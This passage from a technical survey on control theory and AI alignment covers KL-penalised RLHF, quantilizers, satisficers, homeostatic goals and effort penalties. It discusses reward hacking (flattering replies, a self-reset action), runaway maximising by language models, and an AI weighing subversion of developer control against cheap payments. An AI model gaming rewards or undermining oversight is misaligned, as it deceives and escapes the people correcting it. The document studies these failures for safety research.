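The second term vanishes only when p equals p*, so p* is the best policy, and it scores β ln Z. It reweights the reference policy by multiplying the probability of each action by exp(reward/β). KL control has the same solution over many steps, with the future cost v in place of the negative reward.

Developers use this objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where R is the score from a model of people's preferences. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states the objective in this form. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the method "KL-regularized control". There are too many possible replies to list, so training only approximates p*.

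The framework arguably suits language models better than the machines it was designed for. A language model can choose next-state probabilities freely, which few physical controllers can do, because the state is the text so far and each token it adds determines the next state. An agent that also uses tools has less freedom, since it doesn't control how a website or database responds. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, handle such cases by comparing policies over actions and keeping the model of the environment's responses unchanged.

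To see what β does, suppose a model gives one of three replies. The reference policy gives a dull reply 90% of the time, a helpful one 9% of the time and a flattering but false one 1% of the time. The reward model scores them 0, 2 and 4, but the flattering reply is really worth 0.

| β | Dull | Helpful | Flattering | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.18 |
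| 2 | 74% | 20% | 6% | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 43% | 32% | 26% | 1.66 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 14% | 84% | 3.62 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 0% | 0.3% | 99.7% | 3.99 | 0.01 |

The proxy score keeps rising as β falls, but the true reward peaks and then collapses. An error of 4 in the score multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by exp(4/β), or about 7 when β is 2 and about 3,000 when β is 0.5. The penalty therefore delays overoptimization in this example, and someone has to choose a β high enough to avoid the collapse.

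### Where the identity ends

An LQR's penalty on force is zero when the agent does nothing, whereas a KL penalty is zero when the agent follows the default behaviour, whatever that is. If the reference policy already pushes with strength u₀, the Gaussian formula becomes b²(u − u₀)²/(2s²). With u₀ and b equal to 1 and s equal to 0.1, the penalty is 50 nats for an agent that stops pushing and zero for one that keeps pushing at the same strength.

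A KL penalty favours caution only as far as its reference policy is cautious, so it penalises restraint in an agent whose default is vigorous. Suppose a reference model deletes temporary files without asking 99 times in a hundred and asks first the other time. The penalty is then 4.6 nats per decision for always asking first, and 0.01 for always deleting without asking.

Psychologists face the same distinction when they try to explain why some tasks feel effortful. *A translational cross-modal control-cost framework for executive breakdown* treats accumulated control effort and departure from a habitual policy as rival explanations to be tested against data. The two can be hard to separate because, as *Optimal Control Costs of Brain State Transitions in Linear Stochastic Systems* notes, twice the KL divergence equals the expected squared input, weighted by the inverse of the noise, in a linear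 system with Gaussian noise. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter would need to study people who habitually do something strenuous.

The LQR's guaranteed margins carry over to a KL-penalised linear plant if their conditions hold. One condition, that each actuator has a separate penalty, becomes harder to meet because the KL penalty couples actuators whose noise is correlated.

The margins protect against errors in the plant, so they are mostly irrelevant to language models, where the result of adding a token to a text is always known. The uncertainty is in the reward, which the margins do not cover.

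### An adversary who changes the reward

A KL penalty provides one formal guarantee about the reward. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved that the best policy under such a penalty is also the best policy against an adversary who changes the reward to hurt the agent. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out which changes the adversary can make.

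Let Δ(y) be the amount that the adversary takes off the reward for action y, with a negative Δ meaning an increase. The adversary may choose any changes that satisfy

Σ p₀(y) · exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1.

For every such change, the agent's average reward falls by at most β times the KL divergence. This follows from the derivation of p*, in which no policy can score more than β ln Z. The same limit holds with Δ in place of the reward. The condition makes that limit zero or less, so the average loss can't exceed β·KL.

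In the three-reply example with β at 1, the guaranteed reward is 0.75. The worst permitted change gives all three replies this reward, lowering the flattering one from 4 and the helpful one from 2, and raising the dull one from 0. The agent therefore could not do better by switching to another policy.

The condition excludes any change that only lowers rewards. If no Δ is negative and at least one is positive, the sum exceeds 1 (provided the reference policy sometimes takes an action whose Δ is positive). In the example, the flattering reply is worth 4 less than its score and the other scores are right, so the sum is 1.54. The true reward is 0.63, below the guaranteed 0.75.

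The guarantee is strong against moderate errors on replies that the reference policy almost never gives, but weak against the same errors on common replies. When the reference policy gives the flattering reply 1% of the time, the guarantee would hold only if the other two replies were each worth at least 0.78 more than their scores. If it gave the flattering reply once in a million times, an extra 0.00005 would be enough.

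Another version of the guarantee covers errors outside the permitted set. It lowers the guaranteed reward by β times the logarithm of the sum. In the example, this reduces the guaranteed reward by 0.43 to 0.32, which is below the true reward of 0.63. To use this version, developers need to know how large the reward errors are on the reference policy's own replies, and heavy-tailed errors can make the sum infinite.

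Brekelmans and colleagues found that a stronger penalty widens the set of permitted changes but lowers the guaranteed reward. The KL penalty doesn't account for how uncertain each score is, so it treats a rare, well-tested reply and a rare, dubious one alike. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) adds a second adversary, which can lower a score further when the reward model's estimate is less certain. With Gaussian uncertainty and a weight of 1, a score of 4 with a standard deviation of 2 counts as 2, the same as a score of 2 with almost no uncertainty. The weights on this adversary and the KL penalty serve different purposes, but the paper sets them equal for simplicity.

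None of these adversaries can tamper with the plant, but Dvijotham and Todorov describe a game in which the adversary can change the next-state probabilities after the controller has chosen them. The controller's penalty in that game is a Rényi divergence, one of a family of measures that includes KL. Ordinary KL control is the limit in which the penalty on the adversary's changes is so large that it makes none, so it gives no protection against this tampering.

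### Perrier's case for control theory

Perrier calls for more control theory in alignment research partly because, he argues, much current work consists of observations about particular models, with no guarantee that they generalise. He proposes a stack of ten layers, from hardware to government policy. Researchers would specify what they can measure and adjust at each layer and how the layers affect one another.

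Perrier's worked example is less convincing. It treats training as a linear plant whose state is the model's weights, and assumes that a safety score is a known weighted sum of those weights plus noise. A Kalman filter estimates the weights from the score, and an LQR adjusts them. Perrier presents it as a toy model, but it treats the wrong thing as unknown. Developers can read a model's weights exactly, but they don't know how the weights determine safety, which the example takes as given.

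The example also has problems under its own assumptions. One score can't track many weights, because if the score is, say, the sum of two weights, their difference can drift forever without affecting it. When noise affects every weight independently, the equation for Perrier's steady filter has no solution for a model with more than one weight. Even when a solution exists, the design is an LQG controller, and Doyle showed that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margins.

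Perrier answers the objection that AI systems are too complex by arguing that control theory has methods for uncertain systems and that approximate models can still give useful bounds. He also responds to the objection that agents will exploit any formal objective. All optimisation has this problem, he says, and control theory at least has worst-case methods that can allow for it.

KL control supports Perrier's argument better than his own example does. Developers can compute the reference policy's probabilities, the formula for the best policy is exact, and the adversarial reading gives the kind of worst-case guarantee he has in mind. But that guarantee requires someone to bound the reward errors in advance, and the theory provides no way to find the bound. Perrier makes a good case for using control theory to work out what follows from an assumption about the reward. His case for making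 it central is weaker, because much of the difficulty in alignment is finding out whether that assumption is true.

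## Agents that stop at enough: satisficing, quantilizers and bounded needs, from 2015

Some researchers doubt that anyone can bound a reward's errors in advance, so they have looked for agents that optimize the reward less strongly, much as a thermostat with an error band does nothing when the room is close to the target temperature. But a thermostat reacts only to the present error, while an agent that plans ahead can find more to do even when its goal looks complete.

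### Making sure of a finished goal

Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI whose task is to paint one car pink. The goal is worth 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. But the AI can't be certain that it has succeeded, and it prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance. It will therefore prefer to paint every car within reach if that makes success very slightly more likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the same problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI that has made a million paperclips keeps working because it can never rule out a miscount.

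Suppose the paint job fails one time in ten, and each inspection catches and repairs nine in ten of the remaining failures. The first inspection adds 0.09 to the expected score, the second 0.009 and the third 0.0009. The gain never reaches zero, so an agent with no penalty for inspecting never stops. If each inspection has a penalty of 0.001, the agent stops after two, and if the penalty is a millionth, it stops after five. A goal that can be finished therefore still needs an effort penalty, although a very small one may be enough.

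The heat-pump room shows how this differs from a dead zone. A thermostat with a dead zone of half a degree ignores an error of 0.3 °C. Suppose an agent earns 1 point if tomorrow's temperature is within half a degree of 20 °C, and its forecast errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. It has an 84% chance of earning the point if it forecasts 20.3 °C and a 98.8% chance if it forecasts 20 °C, so it corrects the error that the thermostat ignores. It would also gain by sealing the windows or locking out the occupants if that made the temperature more predictable.

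Unlike the controller's dead zone, the agent's band limits only what counts as success, not what the agent does. Arbital uses the term "mild optimization" for a limit on how hard an agent searches for a better plan. Penalising side effects does not replace that limit, because an agent might work just as hard to minimise them and so find any flaw in how its designers measure them.

### Why a satisficer might build a maximiser

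A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough. For the pink car, it might accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. The agent can then stop early, but it doesn't have to, because a plan with a 99.999999% chance also passes.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, pointed out that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can reach its threshold by becoming a maximiser, since a maximiser with the same goal has at least as high an expected score. This is the easier way when the satisficer's own plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple.

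A reader of Armstrong's post gave an example in which an agent can meet its threshold only by becoming a maximiser. The agent has a threshold of 9 paperclips and appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets 8. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and then 10 if it turns down the 9. An agent that satisfices at every step takes the 9, so before the toss it expects 8.5, which is below its threshold. If it becomes a maximiser before the toss, it will hold out for 10, which raises its expected total to 9 and meets the threshold.

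Other readers replied that the agent could avoid this by choosing a whole strategy at the start, including the decision to turn down the 9. They also asked why a satisficer that already meets its threshold would change. Armstrong answered that such an agent is indifferent, because staying the same and becoming a maximiser both meet the threshold. This claim is weaker than the post's title suggests. It shows that satisficing does not rule out dangerous plans, but the agent's choice depends on how it picks among acceptable plans, which the definition of a satisficer does not specify.

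A threshold on expected value can also let through bad gambles. A 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10 paperclips, so it passes a threshold of 9 even though it will almost certainly produce nothing. The designer could exclude this gamble by counting at most 9 paperclips in any outcome before taking the average. But then the average reaches 9 only if success is certain, so the agent again has a reason to keep making sure it has succeeded.

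### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a rule for choosing among acceptable plans. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. The designer starts with a reference distribution, such as the actions people usually take in a situation. The agent ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from it at random. When q is 1, the agent imitates the reference distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

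The safety guarantee takes two steps to derive. Let p₀(a) be the reference probability of action a. The quantilizer drops the actions below the cut and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by 1/q to make them add up to 1, so for every action

p(a) ≤ p₀(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative and which the designer need not know. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

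expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the reference.

Suppose people doing a job cause an accident once in every 10,000 attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes an accident in at most one of every 100 attempts. It reaches that limit only if every action that leads to an accident ranks in the top 1%, for instance because cutting a safety check always improves the score. If accidents are equally common throughout the ranking, the rate stays at one in 10,000.

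The next table also shows what the agent gains, on the assumption that scores under the reference follow a bell curve.

| Fraction q | Average score above the reference, in standard deviations | Accident rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | no limit |

Every tenfold cut in q raises the possible accident rate tenfold but improves the score by less each time. A designer who is unsure about the harm therefore has good reason to stop at a moderate q.

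Taylor proved that no policy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score than a quantilizer. A policy that made any action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference does would break the limit if that action were the only harmful one. The best policy therefore gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows and the others none.

A KL penalty has no such limit for individual actions. In the earlier example with three replies, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 raises the flattering reply from 1% to 10% and the helpful one from 9% to 90%, for an average true reward of 1.8. KL control achieves at most about 0.64, whatever the penalty weight. The quantilizer's result depends on flattery being rare. If the reference policy flattered 10% of the time, the same quantilizer would always flatter.

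Armstrong's problem is that nothing stops a satisficer from delegating its task to a maximiser. A quantilizer also avoids this problem if the reference distribution makes building a maximiser extremely unlikely, because a quantilizer with q = 0.01 builds one at most 100 times as often as the people it imitates.

The guarantee therefore depends on the quality of the reference. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. Harm under the reference is then already large, and people accept it because the benefits are equally large. A quantilizer may multiply the harm without keeping the benefits. Arbital raises the opposite concern, that if good long-term outcomes are very unlikely under the reference, a quantilizer would fail to achieve them.

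Carey's *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019) examines when a quantilizer is the best choice for an agent that learns from demonstrations. If the demonstrations are adequate and the proxy reward overestimates performance, quantilizing gives a better guarantee than the alternatives. If the proxy underestimates performance, either plain imitation or full optimisation gives the better guarantee. A designer therefore needs to know whether the proxy overestimates or underestimates performance, but not by how much.

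Developers can build a simple quantilizer by drawing 1,000 plans from the reference, scoring them, and picking one of the best ten at random. Here q is 1%, so no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the reference. Sampling is impractical when q is tiny, because a q of one in a billion would require billions of plans. Training a network to quantilize directly is harder, and one participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called it an open problem.

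### Many choices in a row

The bound weakens when an agent makes many choices. Suppose the agent with q = 0.01 makes 100 separate choices, each with an accident rate of at most one in 100. Its expected number of accidents is still at most 100 times that of the people it imitates, but its chance of at least one accident is up to 63%, compared with 1% for those people.

Quantilizing each choice separately gives much weaker protection against harm that requires a combination of choices. Suppose that emptying a company's account takes five unusual payments in a row, and that clerks make each of these payments once in 100 times, independently. The clerks would empty the account by chance once in 10 billion attempts. If the agent quantilizes each payment separately with q = 0.01, it can make all five with certainty. Each choice raises the odds by a factor of at most 100, and these factors multiply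 to as much as 10 billion over five choices.

The agent could instead quantilize whole sequences of payments. The bound then applies to the sequence, so the agent empties the account at most once in 100 million attempts, but it is also much less useful. Over 100 independent choices of equal importance, an agent that quantilizes each one gains 2.67 standard deviations per choice, or 267 in total. An agent that picks from the top 1% of whole sequences gains only about 27, because good and bad choices mostly cancel out over a long sequence.

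*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) extended quantilizers to Markov decision processes, the standard model of sequential decisions. Kosoy replaced the unknown harm of a whole plan with an unknown penalty in the reward, and found an algorithm that runs in reasonable time. It generalises repeated quantilizing under the assumption that the harms of different choices are independent. That assumption suits separate accidents better than it suits the five payments.

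### Aspirations instead of maxima

A satisficer's goal has a lower limit but no upper one. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes agents whose goals can have both. The user chooses quantities to measure and a set of acceptable values for their expected totals, called an aspiration. For example, the user might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for no more than one euro each. If the aspiration for the pink car is a success rate between 95% and 96%, a plan with a 99.999999% success rate does not meet it.

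The agent passes the aspiration along from step to step. Suppose it has two days to buy five apples on average, from a shop that sells packs of three and allows two packs a day. If it buys one pack on the first day, it still needs two more apples on average, which it can achieve on the second day by buying another pack with a probability of two thirds. It ends up with three or six apples, and the average is five.

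With several quantities, the agent tracks what it can still achieve by using a few reference policies as corner points. At each step it selects one action for each corner that leads towards it, plus one action that it can choose freely. It then picks among these at random, with probabilities that keep the expected totals within the aspiration and give the free choice as much weight as possible. This method always fulfils an aspiration that is feasible at the start, provided that the agent has a correct model of its environment, can observe the state fully, and never returns to an earlier state.

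The guarantee covers only averages. A controller that cools the heat-pump room to 0 °C on half of all days and heats it to 40 °C on the others averages exactly 20 °C. Dima and colleagues therefore use the agent's freedom to choose among policies to make it safer. Many policies usually fulfil an aspiration, while few maximise a reward, so the agent can select cautious actions and still meet its goal. Someone must still define caution, and an agent that pursued it as hard as possible could in turn exploit flaws in that definition.

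### Needs with a set point

Animals regulate their temperature, water and food within limits, a process known as homeostasis. Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, proposes goals of this kind for AI agents. Each need i has a target tᵢ, an actual value xᵢ and a weight wᵢ, and the agent maximises

−Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − tᵢ)².

Squared errors penalize the agent for too much of something as well as too little. Suppose an agent needs ten units of food and ten of water. If its score is the total number of units, 20 of food and none of water scores the same as ten of each. With squared errors and weights of 1, the first option scores −200 and the second scores zero. The agent gains most by attending to whichever need is furthest from its target, and Pihlakas argues that it would stay idle once all needs are met. Such an agent would also have little reason to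 resist when people change its targets.

Pihlakas points to control theory as the most obvious parallel. The formula is mathematically identical to the error term of the linear-quadratic regulator, with one state for each need, but it lacks the regulator's effort penalty. In the one-state plant, the best gain grows without limit as the effort penalty shrinks to zero, so a target alone does not limit how forcefully an agent acts. Under uncertainty, the agent also has a reason to keep acting once its average error is zero. The expected squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance, so the agent can still improve its score by making the world more predictable.

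Pihlakas lists several open problems, some of them familiar from control engineering. An agent that always serves its most urgent need may spend most of its time running between food and water. A band around each target would reduce this switching, just as a dead zone reduces how often a valve moves. A need that the agent can't satisfy is harder, because it always remains the furthest from its target and can take up all of the agent's effort. Pihlakas suggests that the agent must sometimes give up on such a need, but doesn't say when.

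Language models do not reliably stop at enough, even when the task calls for it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether the old worry about runaway maximisers applies to them, using simple, long-running tasks that resemble control problems, such as keeping one or several quantities near a target. The models showed what the title calls "notable runaway-optimiser-like" failures. They failed at different points in a run, but their behaviour afterwards usually followed a typical pattern. A short test could end before the failure and miss it.

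*SimulCost* (2026) found related behaviour in models that choose settings for physics simulations, where every attempt uses more computation. Experts who read the models' reasoning and the simulation logs identified five recurring failures. In one, a model found an adequate solution early but kept searching for the best one, although it had been told that all attempts counted. In another, models chose much finer resolutions than the task required. But some models stopped too early, because they treated a converged simulation as sufficient and ignored other signs of trouble. Pushing models to use less effort in general would make this last failure worse.

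### Giving an AI what it wants cheaply

All of these designs require developers to choose the agent's goal. Redwood Research's 2026 proposal, *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, instead addresses an AI that has already acquired an unintended goal in training. If the goal takes few resources to satisfy, such as getting a high score from a grader, developers could satisfy it for as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control.

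The proposal compares this to feeding people. Hunger has nothing to do with being a good employee, but most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat. The proposal is best suited to an AI that mostly wants to help, is too weak to take over, and cares enough about high scores to cut corners. Developers might need such an AI for safety research that they can't check well. If the AI receives a high score whether or not it cuts corners, it has less reason to produce work that only looks good, and its wish to help has more influence on the result.

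To set the payment, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and a lottery, adjusting the payment until the AI is indifferent. The lottery gives a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing the AI wants most, and a neutral outcome otherwise. If the AI's favourite outcome is worth 1 to it and the neutral outcome 0, the payment is worth 0.99. The AI then does better by subverting the developers only if its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that they will keep paying. At 80% confidence, it would need about a 79% chance of success. An AI that expected to get only half of what it wanted by cooperating would need only a 50% chance.

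This arrangement resembles a saturated actuator, because almost nothing the AI does can raise its payment further. The AI therefore has little reason to cheat, but it may also have little reason to keep trying when its code repeatedly fails tests. Redwood Research expects some loss of usefulness by default and suggests measuring it. A little more training might restore the AI's effort, but it might also teach the AI to want more than the payment.

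A more serious risk is that satisfying one motive leaves the AI acting on another. If 90% of an AI's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is a drive for power, then once the 90% is satisfied the AI may act mostly on the drive for power, although it could still lose what developers give it if they caught it. Developers would therefore need good evidence that nearly all of the AI's unintended motives are easy to satisfy, which is harder than finding one that is. Redwood Research also accepts that the method would not restrain an AI far more powerful than humanity.

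Finding out what an AI wants may be the biggest obstacle. In two small trials, Claude 4.6 Opus, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones, generally denied having such preferences. In one trial it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity plus $5 for doing the task well, and the experimenter paid. An AI might deny having preferences because it has none, because it doubts that anyone will pay, or because it expects people to disapprove, and these trials can't show which.

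### A capped reward that stopped an agent from learning

Proponents of bounded goals usually argue that such goals leave an agent little to gain from extreme behaviour. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether this is enough when an agent has to learn by trial and error. In a small grid world, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It earned nearly 1 point for a quick solution and nothing for failing.

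Metoyer added a second reward based on three needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each need h started at 0.5 and grew a little at every step, up to a maximum of 1, and the matching event relieved it. The total drive was the sum of the squares,

D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²,

which is 0.75 at the start. At each step the agent earned the fall in D, or lost points if D rose.

The agent could never get more than 0.75 in total reward from its needs in an episode. When it adds up its rewards, each intermediate value of D appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. This leaves the starting drive minus the final drive, and the final drive can't be negative. The limit also holds when the agent discounts later rewards.

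In half of the main runs, Metoyer let the agent cheat. One of its seven actions, which did nothing in the other runs, reset all three needs to zero. Using it at the start earned the full 0.75 points, and after that there was little more to earn. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step and nothing relieves them, each reaches 0.1 after 16 steps and D reaches 0.03. By then the agent has lost 0.03 points, and using the action again only recovers them.

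An agent that never solved the task could therefore earn at most 0.75. Metoyer calculated what an agent could earn by solving the task in 200 random layouts. At the growth rates used with the reset action, the best solution found in each layout earned at least 1.46. These solutions used the reset, but only once or twice on the way to the goal.

The agents learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They solved the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action and in 2 of 80 with it. On a second task, with a different layout and a ball to collect, they succeeded in 20 of 20 runs without the reset and 0 of 20 with it.

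In the main setting, agents with only the task reward succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs without the reset raised this to 20, so the needs were not harmful in themselves. With the reset, which let the agent fill its satisfaction signal by itself, successes fell to 1.

Metoyer then charged the agent for each press:

| Charge per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing | Typical episode length, in steps |
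|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 22 |

With a penalty of 0.1, the agents again completed the task in every run, although they learned more slowly than they did without a reset action. Metoyer had predicted only 3 successes out of 20 at that penalty.

### Why the learner failed although the optimum did not

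The failed agents chose almost at random among the seven actions rather than pressing the reset constantly. In most settings they pressed it less often or only somewhat more often than a random agent would. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, they collected 93 to 96% of the maximum reward available from the needs, but less than half the reward that a good solution would have collected.

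Metoyer's explanation is that an agent acting at random already does well on the needs. It presses the reset about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps the needs close to zero, so it can learn little from that reward except when to press. The goal provides a much larger reward, but an untrained agent rarely reaches it. Almost every failed agent reached the goal early in training, typically within the first 27,000 or so of its 2 million steps, but very few had begun to learn the route before their success rate fell.

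PPO may have made this worse by rescaling its learning signals within each batch of experience. Frequent small rewards from the reset could determine the scale and leave an occasional success with little influence on learning. Metoyer could not test this by switching the rescaling off, because agents with only the task reward then also failed in all 20 runs.

The sizes of the penalties fit this explanation. An agent that acts at random presses 91 times per episode, so a penalty of 0.01 per press subtracts about 0.9 points, roughly as much as the agent can gain by meeting its needs. A penalty of 0.1 subtracts about 9 points, which makes pressing less by far the most obvious way to improve. An optimal agent responds to much smaller penalties. In a simplified version of the task with the slower growth rate, it stops using the reset once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011, because picking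 up the key and opening the door relieve its needs anyway.

The MIT rule for adaptive control also had a sensible objective, but its control loop became unstable when it adapted too quickly. Metoyer's agents failed without becoming unstable, so the two cases are alike only in that a learning process did not reach the good solution its objective favoured. Analysing incentives would not have predicted either failure.

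The cap on the reward still seems to have helped against another kind of cheating. Without the reset action, some agents learned to drop the key and pick it up repeatedly, which relieved one need while the other two stayed high. With rescaling on, 18 of 20 agents did this when needs grew by 1/30 per step, and none did when they grew by 1/160. With rescaling off, no agent with capped needs did it, but all 20 agents that received a fixed, unlimited bonus per event did, with about 297 pick-ups per episode.

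Metoyer tested one learning algorithm, PPO, on two small tasks, and never varied the setting that rewards PPO for acting unpredictably. That setting could matter a lot, because the failed agents acted almost as unpredictably as possible. Metoyer also speculates that language model training might have a similar problem if a model's reward combined its own assessment of its work with a rare reward for real success, but the experiment provides no evidence about language models.

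## Charging agents for actions, tokens and tool calls, and setting the price, from 2017

Metoyer's agents learned their task again once they lost a tenth of a point for each press of the reset. Developers similarly penalize a robot's motor commands, and both the words a language model uses to reason and its calls to outside tools. For robots, the penalty is often the LQR's effort term, included in the reward of an agent that learns by trial and error.

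### Robots that learn to push at full strength

*Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko–Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (Rodrigues, 2026) comes close to applying the control effort penalty literally to a learning agent. The paper trains an agent to calm a vibrating beam, using a reward that penalises both vibration energy and control effort, and compares it with an LQR for the same beam. Many other robot-learning rewards favour speed or accuracy and include little or no effort penalty. Agents trained on them tend to switch between full force in opposite directions, which engineers call bang-bang control.

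Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain this with optimal control theory. Suppose the agent can push with any strength a between −1 and 1, and let w be the future reward that it gains per unit of push at this instant. Over a very short time the benefit is simply wa, so the agent chooses a to maximise wa minus the penalty:

| Penalty | Best push |
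|---|---|
| None | full force, in the direction given by the sign of w |
| Absolute value, \|a\| | nothing while w is between −1 and 1, otherwise full force |
| Square, a² | w/2, up to the limit of 1 |

Without a penalty, it is best to push as hard as possible whenever there is any reason to push. With an absolute-value penalty, the best choice is either not to push or to push as hard as possible. This penalty allowed intermediate moves in the earlier one-step problem because a long move could overshoot the target, but nothing can overshoot in an instant. The squared penalty produces intermediate pushes, but the best push is w/(2r) up to the limit, so it often reaches the limit when the penalty weight r is small.

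Seyde and colleagues tested how much intermediate levels of force matter by restricting four learning algorithms to full force in either direction. On most of the simulated robot tasks, the restricted agents did about as well as agents that could choose any level of force. The unrestricted agents mostly chose the extremes anyway. An exception was a task of swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, where the reward includes a penalty on action. The unrestricted agent used full force to raise the pole and almost none to balance it.

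Full-force switching does no damage in a simulator, where motors don't wear out or overheat. Agents can learn it even when the best controller is obvious. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) built a noiseless plant whose next state is its present state plus the action. The ideal action equals the error, a gain of exactly 1, but their agents learned to act much like an on-off thermostat and oscillated around the target.

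### Penalties on size, rate and gain

An engineer can penalise the size of a command or its change since the previous step, and the two penalties discourage different behaviour. A constant command of 1 has a squared size of 1 and a squared change of zero. A command that alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 has a squared size of 0.01 but a squared change of 0.04. A size penalty therefore discourages the steady thrust a drone needs to hover, while a penalty on change discourages rapid switching but not steady thrust.

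Mysore and colleagues tested a rate penalty on a real racing drone, together with a second penalty that grows when the controller responds differently to nearly identical states. The second is in effect a penalty on gain. They applied both directly to the neural network's outputs during training, without putting them into the reward. The comparison was with a conventional PID controller and with the best agent from Neuroflight, an earlier project whose designers had tuned the reward by hand to get smooth flight. In real flights the results were:

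| Controller | Tracking error, degrees per second | Motor current, amps |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.0 | 8.1 |
| Neuroflight | 5.2 | 22.9 |
| Rate penalty only | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| Gain penalty only | 14.9 | 4.6 |
| Both penalties | 9.3 | 4.9 |

Compared with Neuroflight, the two penalties together cut the current by almost 80% and raised the tracking error by almost 80%. Mysore and colleagues considered the larger error acceptable for flight, and all ten of their agents flew safely, whereas most of Neuroflight's had not been fit to fly. But the penalties mainly fixed a problem that learning had introduced, since the PID controller was as accurate as Neuroflight and used about a third of the current.

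Smoothing the commands after training is less reliable. When Mysore and colleagues applied standard filters to a trained network's output in their simple plant, one filter caused a complete loss of control, probably because the network had been trained with commands that took effect immediately.

A penalty can also keep an agent away from its actuator limits. In Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, the reward for a small aircraft includes a squared rate penalty and a term

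0.05 · ln(m + 0.000001)

for each of four controls, where m is the remaining margin, 1 in steady flight and 0 at the limit. At half margin this term subtracts 0.03 points per step, and at the limit it subtracts 0.69. Perfect tracking earns 2.4 points per step, so a large enough improvement in tracking could still justify running one control at its limit. The network also receives m as an input, which is information that the Gripen's stick did not give its pilot.

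### When a penalty stops learning or moves the effort

The LQR's designer calculates the best response to a penalty, but a learning agent has to search for it, and the penalty affects the search. Seyde and colleagues added a penalty on action to tasks in which rewards were rare. Agents that were free to choose small actions failed completely, because they reduced the penalty by acting less and never discovered the reward. Agents restricted to full force solved the same tasks, since nothing they did could lower the penalty. Metoyer's penalty helped learning because it applied to a distraction, whereas this one applied to the movements agents needed in order to explore.

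Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, had the same difficulty when they taught simulated human bodies with up to 90 muscles to walk. Their effort penalty is

αa³ + w₁(u − u_prev)² + w₂N,

where a is muscle activity, u is the signal to the muscles, u_prev is the signal one step earlier, and N counts the muscles whose activity exceeds a certain level. It therefore combines penalties on size, rate and the number of muscles in use. A value of α high enough to produce efficient walking made learning collapse if it applied from the start. Schumacher and colleagues therefore started α at zero and raised it only while the body was walking well.

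The walkers remained capable despite the penalty. On uneven ground that was not part of its training, the simplest model walked 10.4 metres on average, compared with 2.5 metres for a standard reflex-based controller, and used about a third as much muscle effort by that measure.

But the walkers also found a way to stay upright without incurring the effort penalty, which applied only to muscles. They bent their knees backwards until the joints locked, so the skeleton carried the load and the muscles could relax. Schumacher and colleagues added a "pain" penalty for pressing a joint against its limit and for landing with a force above 1.2 times body weight. The researchers could see the problem by watching the model walk, and they knew how a human knee should bend. Developers of a software agent may have no comparable picture of normal behaviour to check against.

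### Tokens and tool calls

A language model that reasons before it answers writes out its working, often thousands of tokens of it. Each token takes computing time, so developers add a length penalty. The simplest reward is

R = C − αn,

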